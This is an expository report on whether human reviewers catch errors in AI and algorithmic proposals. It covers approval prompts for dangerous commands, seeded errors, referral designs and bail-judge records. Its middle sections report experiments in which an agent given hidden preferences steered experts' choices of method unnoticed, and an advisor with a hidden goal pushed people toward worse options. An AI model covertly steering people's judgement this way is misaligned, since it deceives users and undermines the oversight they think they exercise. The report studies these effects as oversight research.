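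Detection also got worse as sessions went on. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A reviewer who weighs effort against reward, as in the model by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, would show a similar decline, because each harmless prompt is a reason to expect another. Tiredness and habit would also produce the decline, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized. If it depended on the tester's pace, the people who got past 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start.

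The test environment could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer working on a real project. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was more obviously dangerous than real mistakes often are. In ordinary use people approve 97% of these prompts, which doesn't suggest that they check much more closely outside the laboratory.

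Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% could mean either that about one tester in seven checks everything or that every tester checks about one prompt in seven. An employer would respond to the first by choosing reviewers more carefully, and to the second by changing the work. The decline over a session suggests that the work is at least part of the problem.

A bigger gap in the results is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 commands, the classifier would catch 89 of the 100 dangerous ones and the testers about 14. But if the classifier also blocked 1% of the safe commands, it would cause 999 needless stops. In Claude Code, a needless stop usually does little harm, because the agent looks for another route or asks the user. At an insurer, the same error rate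 could lead to the refusal of 999 valid claims.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Anthropic doesn't say who chose the dangerous commands or whether it had trained the classifier on similar ones, which might have inflated the 89%. This would less easily explain why six out of seven testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

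Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business is running live. This advice is compatible with the experiment, because a person who reviews one important change a week is in a different position from a tester facing the fifty-first prompt of the session.

### Corrections that miss the errors

Many proposals are numbers, which a reviewer can adjust rather than only approve or stop. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova studied how people use this option and summarised the results in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. In autumn 2021, they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict other people's maths test results from short personal profiles. The students could get an estimate either from a statistical model or from other people. Sele and Chugunova had matched the two sources so that their estimates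 for each profile were almost identical, but the students knew only that both were equally accurate on average and typically missed by 15 to 20 percentiles.

The students chose the model over the human source 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate unchanged. When they could adjust it, they chose the model 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate.

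Students were less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did adjust a large error, they tended to make a smaller change. This pattern is more troubling than the average adjustment, because an employer wants a safeguard to correct large errors more often and by more than small ones.

A lack of information probably explains part of this. If a profile makes a student look weaker than they are, it will mislead both the model and a person reading it. The model's estimate will then look right, so the person will leave it alone. Sele and Chugunova say that the result is likely to depend on the reviewer's expertise and access to the facts, and on the algorithm's reliability. A claims handler who can telephone the customer has more information than the students who took part, so the experiment is more relevant to a handler who sees only the summary.

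If people accept an algorithm more readily when they are allowed to overrule it, an approval step can benefit an organisation even when it makes decisions worse. The organisation could then have a reason to keep the step without ever measuring whether it corrects errors.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated.

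Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The professionals' oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

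These professionals went against the AI in 45% of cases, so they can't have been approving everything automatically. But they rejected the fair system as often as the biased one, which means they weren't reacting to the bias. Their review was no better at catching discrimination than overriding a fixed share of proposals regardless of content. An auditor who saw only the 45% figure might take it as proof of serious review.

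Discrimination is also difficult to spot in a single file. A recommendation to refuse a foreign applicant a loan may be correct, and the problem becomes visible only when somebody compares many refusals with the applications. A professional deciding case by case can miss it even if experienced, attentive and unhurried. That supports Baum and Laux's proposal for a second layer of review that looks at patterns. The experiment also suggests that changing the algorithm can achieve something the reviewers did not, at least for gender.

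Doctors who check AI-drafted replies to patients receive a complete text and can edit any part of it. Most research on these drafts doesn't measure whether doctors catch errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of them published between 2023 and 2025, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages. In the live pilots, doctors rarely used the drafts, and when they did, they almost always edited them before sending.

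Frequent editing shows that somebody read the text, but not that they removed the mistakes. Researchers often measure editing by edit distance, which counts how much of the text changed, so rewording a greeting can count for more than correcting a dose. The doctors also used few of the drafts. They may have picked the ones that looked good and written their own replies to the other messages, a choice that a claims handler who must work through a queue doesn't have.

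Some of the errors are rare. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test by Tse and colleagues of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, on messages about patients aged 12 to 17. In fewer than 1% of cases, the model disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for. Telling a parent what a teenager told the doctor in confidence can do real harm, but a doctor checking for such disclosures would find none in more than 99 of every 100 messages. The testers in Anthropic's experiment became less likely to catch a danger after a much shorter run of harmless prompts.

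### Choices with no single right answer

Unlike planted errors, many professional decisions have no single correct answer, because two competent people could reasonably decide differently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested who really makes such decisions when an expert works with an AI agent. Anthropic presented the trial to the public in October 2026 in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*.

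Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, analysed data with Claude Code. The work took about an hour, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an account on a German site about AI. In the scenario, the board of a fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to extend its advisory service for members to all farms or stop it. The board would extend the service only if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%.

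The board hadn't defined productivity, and the analysts had to settle other questions of method as well. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, gives the options for each decision:

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in the two groups (difference-in-differences) | Levels, with statistical adjustment for differences between farms |
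| Which farms to assess | Those enrolled in the service | The full membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |

Each of these choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to push it above or below the board's threshold, according to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

For every decision, a virtual coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. The agent received this preference in hidden instructions. It had to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants didn't know that the agent had an assigned preference.

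Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Reversing the agent's preference changed the share of analysts who picked a given option by 72 percentage points. When the agent disagreed with a choice an analyst had already made, the analyst switched 60% of the time, which was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed.

KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, so there was usually no earlier view to overturn. In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent argued well for one option but rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other.

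Afterwards, the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The Transmitter describes similar behaviour by experts in an experiment from long before AI agents, in which estate agents and students valued properties after seeing manipulated listing prices. The prices influenced both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it.

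This kind of deference is different from missing an error. When software looks up the weather for the wrong postcode, a reviewer with enough time can find the right one, but nothing in the cooperative's data could have shown that yield per hectare was a mistake. As Herdağdelen and colleagues point out, research on overreliance normally assumes a right answer, because otherwise nobody can say which recommendations a person should have rejected. Without one, detection rates and wrongful override rates have no meaning. A reviewer who caught every error would still approve the analysis, and seeded errors would not show who had shaped it. The researchers could detect the agent's influence only because they randomised its preference.

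When both options are defensible, an analyst who accepts the agent's suggestion loses little and saves some thought. The harm falls on the people who rely on the analyst's signature. The board believed it was getting an expert's judgement about which measure suited its farms, but it mostly got the result of coin flips. Weighting by production gives large farms more influence over the answer than small ones, which members of a cooperative might care about. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the analysts had formal authority over the method, but the agent had most of the real authority.

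When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned preference, as in ordinary use, it still chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Several analysts using the same agent could therefore agree for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. A second signature from a reviewer who used that agent would be a less independent check than it appears.

The effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. A fifth coin flip determined whether the agent favoured extending or stopping the service, and this shifted recommendations by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. With so few participants, the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. The agent's opinion may have mattered less at this stage because the analysts already had a number and the board's threshold to compare it with.

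But that number depended on the earlier choices. The agent's preferences on the four questions of method predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or stop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82% is less certain than the 86% because it comes from an exploratory analysis of a small sample. If it holds up, a reviewer can make the final decision quite independently and still reach the conclusion that the earlier steps led to.

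The trial has other limitations. The agent had instructions to take a side, which probably made it more insistent than usual. The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but were new to farming, so they may have had weak views about what to measure. Just under a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. It is also unclear how many participants were persuaded and how many went along without being convinced.

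The trial also produced figures on time and quality. Of 61 analysts recruited, 11 chose to work without the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report from another Chinese technology site, gives the comparison:

| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 90 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Analyses with serious defects in method or code | 55% | 6% |

The comparison was not randomised, so the 11 people who declined the agent may have differed from the others in skill, motivation or working habits, and 55% of 11 is only 6 people. Still, the gap in defects is very wide, and the agent plausibly wrote more reliable code than tired humans. The analysts who followed the agent probably made fewer errors, while making fewer of the decisions themselves.

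Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a September 2026 experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues. The 233 participants considered everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, each with one best option and three worse ones. Some got an advisor with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, unlike the agent in the previous trial, which argued honestly for a reasonable one. This raised the odds that they would prefer the worse option by roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% still called the basic version of that advisor helpful, and 78.9% said the same of a version with extra persuasion techniques. Reviewers' satisfaction with a tool is therefore weak evidence that its proposals are good.

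Expertise may protect people better against invalid work than against a one-sided choice between valid methods. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, neither experience nor education reliably reduced deference. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, describe 20 professionals who talked through their thinking while doing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less. Experts can recognise an invalid method because it conflicts with what they know, but they have much less reason to object to a choice between two valid methods. The study is small, though, and the participants decided for themselves how much to delegate.

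### When the two together beat the better one

Whether a person improves on an algorithm is a harder question than whether an algorithm helps a person. An insurer's reviewer can make better decisions with an algorithm's help but still do worse than the algorithm would alone. Researchers call it *augmentation* when a person with an AI does better than the person alone, and *synergy* when the pair does better than either alone.

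The standard work on this is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that human-AI pairs did better on average than people alone, but significantly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses were in decision tasks, while pairs made gains in creating content. Pairs outperformed both the person and the AI when the person alone was better than the AI, but adding a person usually lowered performance when the AI alone was better.

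Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, so newer systems might have changed the picture. In the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone, there was no clear overall effect in either direction. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a much larger successor to the 2024 study, suggests that the problem has not gone away:

| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
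| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

These figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. If results follow a bell curve, +0.53 means that the average person with an AI does better than about 70% of people without one. The loss of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52, which includes the older figure, so there is no good evidence that the loss has grown. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and most of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office.

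Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* came with a measurement of the AI working alone. The rest can show augmentation but not whether the person contributed anything. The two are easily confused. Suppose, for example, that a person working alone gets 10% of cases wrong and, as a reviewer, corrects 60% of an algorithm's errors but makes 2% of its right answers wrong.

| | Algorithm alone | Person alone | Person reviewing the algorithm |
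|---|---|---|---|
| Weak algorithm | 20% wrong | 10% wrong | 9.6% wrong |
| Strong algorithm | 2% wrong | 10% wrong | 2.8% wrong |

With the weak algorithm, the pair makes slightly fewer errors than either the person or the algorithm alone. With the strong one, the pair's error rate is 2.8%, well below the person's 10% but above the algorithm's 2%. The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows, so the pattern in the meta-analyses could arise even if people don't check less as algorithms improve.

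*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports Microsoft's trial of its own security software, which compared analysts who sorted reported phishing emails with an AI agent to analysts who worked without one. Those with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many genuine threats per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. This is strong evidence of augmentation, and randomisation makes it more convincing than the comparison of defects in the farming trial. But comparing aided analysts with unaided ones can't show whether the aided analysts improved on the agent's verdicts or merely accepted them.

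People and AI, including generative AI, sometimes do better together than either does alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. Working with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised their performance by an average of 16 percentage points, and working with the stronger GPT-4o raised it by 24. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved on questions the AI could not solve by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers.

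That experiment's results may not apply to approval work. The participants worked with the AI on each question, while a reviewer typically receives a finished proposal. Both models also date from 2024. As models improve, people start out ahead of them on fewer tasks, and those are the tasks that most favoured synergy in the older data.

The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional readers of mammograms, who examined cases with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. Skilled reviewers can apparently do worse by adapting to a tool that is less accurate than they are.

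*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 2024 data and suggests that human–AI pairs could do better when people learn how their decisions turned out and also receive explanations from the AI. Many approval jobs provide little feedback on outcomes. A claims handler may never hear about a wrongly refused claim unless the customer appeals, and may not hear about a wrongly approved one at all.

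## Experiments on changing how review is done

If reviewers miss most errors, an office can change the point at which they see the algorithm's proposal, the information that comes with it, what they are paid for being right, or which cases they review. Any of these changes could raise the wrongful override rate along with the detection rate, and most take some of the time that the algorithm was supposed to save.

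### Judging before seeing the proposal

Someone who sees an answer first tends to look for evidence that fits it. Reviewers who must record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's proposal have to examine the case itself, and can then treat the proposal as a second opinion. This requirement is one form of *cognitive forcing*, the term researchers use for methods that make people think before they accept advice.

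Early evidence in its favour comes from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed online participants pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw them. The averages for the 199 people in the analysis were:

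| Chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The detection rate more than tripled with forcing, from 8% to 27%. But overall accuracy hardly changed, so these participants must have lost about as many correct answers where the AI was right as they gained where it was wrong. The averages imply that the wrongful override rate rose from about 28% to about 33%. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75%, better than all three groups.

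Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of forcing, so judging first may work no better than a 30-second delay. Forcing helped participants who enjoy demanding thinking more than it helped the rest. On questions the AI got wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% in the first group. It rose from 3% to 6% among the others, which could be chance.

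Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help participants in a more recent experiment. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it. In the experiment, its accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and answered, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

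The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of recordings to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there equals the detection rate. It was 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for those who judged first. With 24 people in each group, the margin of error on that 13-point gap is about 14 points either way, so the experiment doesn't establish that judging first does harm. But it makes a large benefit unlikely, at least for this task.

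The unaided answers of the physicians who judged first stayed about equally accurate throughout. From the second block on, their final answers were on average less accurate than their unaided ones, so some physicians apparently abandoned correct answers. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. Afterwards only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system.

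The physicians also introduced errors when the AI was working well. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians 81%, so they changed at least one in ten of its right answers to wrong ones.

Confidence may explain why the two experiments disagree. When the AI misidentified a food, participants could see the right one in the picture, but a physician who thinks they hear a faint murmur may not be sure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 trials in which people's first answers differed from the AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36% when it was highest. Only 27 people took part, but the pattern fits the heart-sound results. Analysts in the farming trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues also often gave up their initial choice when the agent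 disagreed.

A reviewer who judges before seeing the algorithm's output has to work through the case by hand, so a claim that took 20 minutes without an algorithm still takes about 20 minutes. Schlicker and colleagues expect judging first to lengthen diagnosis, though they think it could help physicians keep their skills.

If reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's proposal, an auditor can count how often they changed it to match. An ordinary approval doesn't show this because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, someone who agrees with an AI may have held the same view anyway. This makes judging first more attractive as a measurement on a sample of cases than as a rule for all of them.

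### Explanations

An explanation can give the reviewer something to check, or it can make a wrong proposal sound well founded. Which it does depends largely on whether it shows the step that went wrong. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the explanation listed possible replacements with their carbohydrate savings and flavour similarity, but the AI had made its mistake earlier, when it failed to recognise the food with the most carbohydrates. A refusal letter can have the same fault if it explains at length why the policy excludes claims without a storm but doesn't mention which postcode the software looked up.

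People who saw those explanations caught only 8% of the errors. Buçinca and colleagues had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so the suggestions alone might have misled people just as badly. Telling participants how confident the AI was, in cases where it was unsure, made no significant difference.

Other experiments are more favourable to explanations. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians diagnosed most accurately when AI advice came with marks on the image, and those who were not specialists in the task benefited considerably. But all the advice in that experiment was correct, so physicians could go wrong only by departing from it, and anything that made them more deferential would have raised their scores. The result shows that explanations can reduce wrongful overrides, but not whether they help physicians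 detect wrong advice.

*First Impressions* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. The reflection may have mattered more than the explanations, since the analysts in the farming trial also received reasons and most simply repeated them later.

Seeing the inputs behind a proposal and any evidence against it would help a reviewer more than reading reasons written to support it, which are probably the least useful kind of explanation. This can also save time, because a reviewer can read a postcode on the screen in a few seconds but may need minutes to find it in another system.

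### Worse algorithms and better pay

Athey, Bryan and Gans suggested on theoretical grounds that an organisation might want a less reliable AI to keep its staff alert. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters hired through a freelance platform. They decided which applicants to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. Each recruiter handled 44 applications, of which the last 32 counted. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua could tell which decisions were right.

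He randomly gave recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was practically perfect. The recruiters knew which accuracy to expect. Adding his estimated effects to the average for recruiters without AI gives these results:

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
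| Right decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

The clearest effect was that recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than the others. The one-point difference in right decisions between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI were further ahead on a ten-point scale that also accounts for their confidence, but that result is borderline (p = 0.06).

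Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), overstates Dell'Acqua's finding when it reports that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. Dell'Acqua estimated that recruiters with the high-quality, 85% accurate AI did slightly better than those with none, though not significantly.

The published averages also allow a rough estimate of what the recruiters did with right and wrong recommendations. For every 100 applications:

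| | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 25 | 15 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 24 | 8 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 23 | 18 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | about 25 | about 26 |

The detection rate was therefore about 95% with the weaker AI and 52% with the stronger one. These figures come from rounded estimates, and 95% seems too high for people who made the right decision only 72% of the time on their own. But the lower rate with the stronger AI supports Dell'Acqua's claim that recruiters paid less attention when the algorithm was better.

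A firm may still be better off buying the more accurate AI. The 85% AI without recruiters would have made the right decision 85% of the time. The 75% AI with recruiters, who spent 50% longer on each application, made the right decision 75% of the time. The recruiters' biggest problem was overruling too many good recommendations. They did this even with the perfect AI, which improved experienced recruiters' decisions by 11 percentage points and less experienced recruiters' decisions by 17. A firm might still want recruiters for tasks the experiment didn't cover, such as spotting applicants who have tailored their CVs to the software.

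Dell'Acqua offered all the recruiters a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, on top of an average rate of about $40 an hour, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the bonus had. Buçinca and colleagues offered a prize to the top performers. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people 35 cents for each statement they correctly classified as true or false, with a chance of winning another $20. People still made many avoidable mistakes in all three experiments, so modest pay for accuracy isn't enough to solve the problem. Larger payments or a requirement to justify decisions to a colleague might do more, but these experiments didn't compare either with an alternative.

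An employer who wants to pay reviewers for accuracy must first know which decisions were right. The bonus also has to fall when a reviewer wrongly overrides the algorithm, because a reviewer who earns money only for catching errors has an incentive to reject anything that looks slightly odd.

### Seeded errors

Seeded errors provide some of those known answers. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a response to the heart-sound study, the business adviser Neely (2026) advises executives who count human oversight as a safeguard to place known errors among the cases, record what share of them reviewers notice, and fix in advance the conditions under which the system has to hand a case to a person. This proposal is untested. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows that it is feasible to measure how many seeded errors reviewers notice, but each tester saw only one, so the experiment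 can't show whether repeated seeding makes people better at review.

One reason to think it might is that seeds make errors less rare. In the earlier example based on the model by Huang and colleagues, a reviewer stopped checking when only 2% of proposals were wrong. If an office adds 32 seeded errors to 1,000 such proposals, about 5% of what the reviewer sees is wrong. If the reviewer values catching a seed as much as catching a real error, the model predicts 1.8 minutes of checking per case and a detection rate of 60%. The reviewer would spend about 31 hours checking and correct 12 of the 20 real errors. However, the model leaves out wrongful overrides, and a reviewer who expects seeded errors may start to reject good proposals.

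The other reason is that the office can give reviewers feedback on what they missed while they still remember the case. But evidence on feedback in general is discouraging. Agarwal and colleagues showed participants the true answer after every statement, and the participants remained overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Dell'Acqua's recruiters learned whether they were right on each of their first 12 applications, and those with the 85% accurate AI still went on to overrule about a fifth of its correct recommendations. Feedback given over months and focused on the errors a particular reviewer tends to miss could work better than a short practice session.

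A seeded error must never take effect. A claims office could intercept seeded cases after the reviewer's decision and before any letter or payment goes out.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

The remedies so far try to make people better at checking proposals. An office can instead let the algorithm decide the cases where it is likely to be right and leave the rest to people. This saves time and prevents people from overriding good decisions.

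Agarwal and colleagues tested this with statements based on Wikipedia. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the probability for each of 30 statements, could search the web, and gave their own verdict.

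When the AI was completely unsure, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When the AI put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had accepted its answer, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would have improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated certainly true than on those it rated fifty-fifty.

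The second stage compared five arrangements, with 2,000 new participants. The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

| Who decides | Right answers | Seconds of human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% | 48 |
| People, who see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 |
| People, who see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 |
| AI if confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% | 20 |
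| AI if confident, otherwise people who don't see its probability for the statement | 74.7% | 16 |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Selective referral scored 1.6 percentage points higher. It also scored 2.6 points higher than having people decide every case with the AI's probability shown, and took less than half the time. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its view of the remaining ones added just 0.2 points, which could be chance. The people in this experiment were useful because they applied their own judgement and research to cases where the AI had little to offer, and they added very little by checking its answers.

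Reviewers in some offices could even decide better without seeing the AI's view. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's opinion as independent evidence when it rests partly on facts the person already has, and so counts those facts twice. In the model, if the AI is weak and the overlap is moderate, the person decides better without the AI's opinion. Agarwal's participants could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't, so their evidence overlapped little. A claims handler who reads the same file as the algorithm is more likely to count facts twice.

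Referral has weaknesses too. Agarwal and colleagues treated all mistakes as equally bad, so their rule lets the AI decide even when it has almost a one-in-three chance of being wrong. That risk is too high for refusing someone a benefit. Referral's advantage over full automation may also disappear as AI improves. When they recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best design still sent a substantial though much smaller share of statements to people, but was only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

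Most importantly, the method depends on the AI's confidence being justified. If a system fails like the one in the heart-sound study but still reports high confidence, reviewers won't see its errors. An office that uses referral therefore needs to check a random sample of the cases it doesn't refer.

### A design for 1,000 cases a day

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and the algorithm's proposals for 50 of them are wrong. It sorts them into three groups:

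| Group | Claims | Wrong proposals | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident payments | 700 | 7 | Algorithm |
| Uncertain cases | 200 | 36 | Person |
| Confident refusals | 100 | 7 | Person |

The confident refusals go to a person because a wrongful refusal hurts the customer more than a wrongful payment hurts the insurer. As in the earlier examples, assume that a 12-minute review catches 60% of errors, that a 2-minute review catches 20%, and that reviewers spoil 1% of right proposals either way. The expected results per day are:

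| | Hours of review | Errors corrected | Right proposals spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| All 1,000 claims, 2 minutes each | 33 | 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 |
| All 1,000 claims, 12 minutes each | 200 | 30 | 9.5 | 29.5 |
| The 300 referred claims, 12 minutes each | 60 | 25.8 | 2.6 | 26.8 |

Referral leaves fewer wrong decisions than careful review of every payment and takes less than a third of the time. If reviewers also checked the 700 payments decided with confidence, they would correct about four errors and introduce about seven.

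The office then needs to find out whether these assumptions hold. It adds 15 seeded errors a day to the referred claims, ten among the uncertain cases and five among the refusals. It models them on mistakes that appeals and audits have uncovered, and tells reviewers that seeding takes place but not which cases are seeded. If n is the number of seeds and d the share caught, the 95% margin of error is about

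1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n)

With a true detection rate of 60% and 20 working days in a month, the estimates have these margins:

| Period | Seeded errors | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 15 | ±25 percentage points |
| One week | 75 | ±11 |
| One month | 300 | ±5.5 |
| Three months | 900 | ±3.2 |

After a month, the office can tell a detection rate of 60% from one of 50% overall, but not for individual reviewers. If it employs 12 reviewers, each sees about 25 seeds a month, and the margin of error for one person is 19 points either way. For refusals alone, the office's monthly margin is just under 10 points. The real uncertainty is greater if many seeds are variations on the same few mistakes.

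Seeds do not measure the errors among the confident payments or the wrongful override rate. To measure the payment errors, staff decide 30 randomly chosen claims from this group by hand each day before they see the algorithm's proposal, and a second person settles any disagreement with the algorithm. Judging first suits this check because it covers only a few cases. A week's 150 claims should normally contain one or two wrong proposals, but seven or eight if the algorithm begins to fail and 5% of its confident payments are wrong.

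To measure wrongful overrides, a second person reopens five of the roughly 28 overrides each day. If the assumptions are right, about 9% of overrides turn a good proposal into a wrong decision, and after a month of checks the estimate has a margin of error of five to six percentage points.

Seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the same person also reopens ten referred claims a day in which the reviewer accepted the proposal. About 6% of these accepted proposals should be wrong if reviewers catch 60% of real errors, and about 11% if they catch only 30%. A month of checks is roughly enough to tell the difference.

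If each case that staff decide by hand or reopen takes 20 minutes, all this measurement takes 18 hours a day, including 3 for the seeds. Ordinary review takes another 60 hours, for a total of 78. Reviewing every claim for 12 minutes would take 200 hours.

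## Records of how often people overrule algorithms at work

Many agencies and software companies keep records that show how reviewers behave at work. Researchers can calculate the override rate from records that include both the algorithm's proposal and the final decision, and they can measure the time spent on each case from timestamps or recordings. Unlike most experiments, these records cover real decisions by people who have their own habits, colleagues and managers. They are much weaker evidence on whether an override was right.

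### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Records of outcomes tend to show only one kind of mistake. When a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody can find out whether that person would have committed a crime. An employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The decision can also change the outcome the algorithm predicted. If the police protect a woman whom a tool rates at high risk, and nobody attacks her, the rating looks like a false alarm even if the protection prevented an attack.

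Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who decide whether defendants go free before trial. The result can depend entirely on whether jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, which cannot be observed. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. Depending on whether all or none of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

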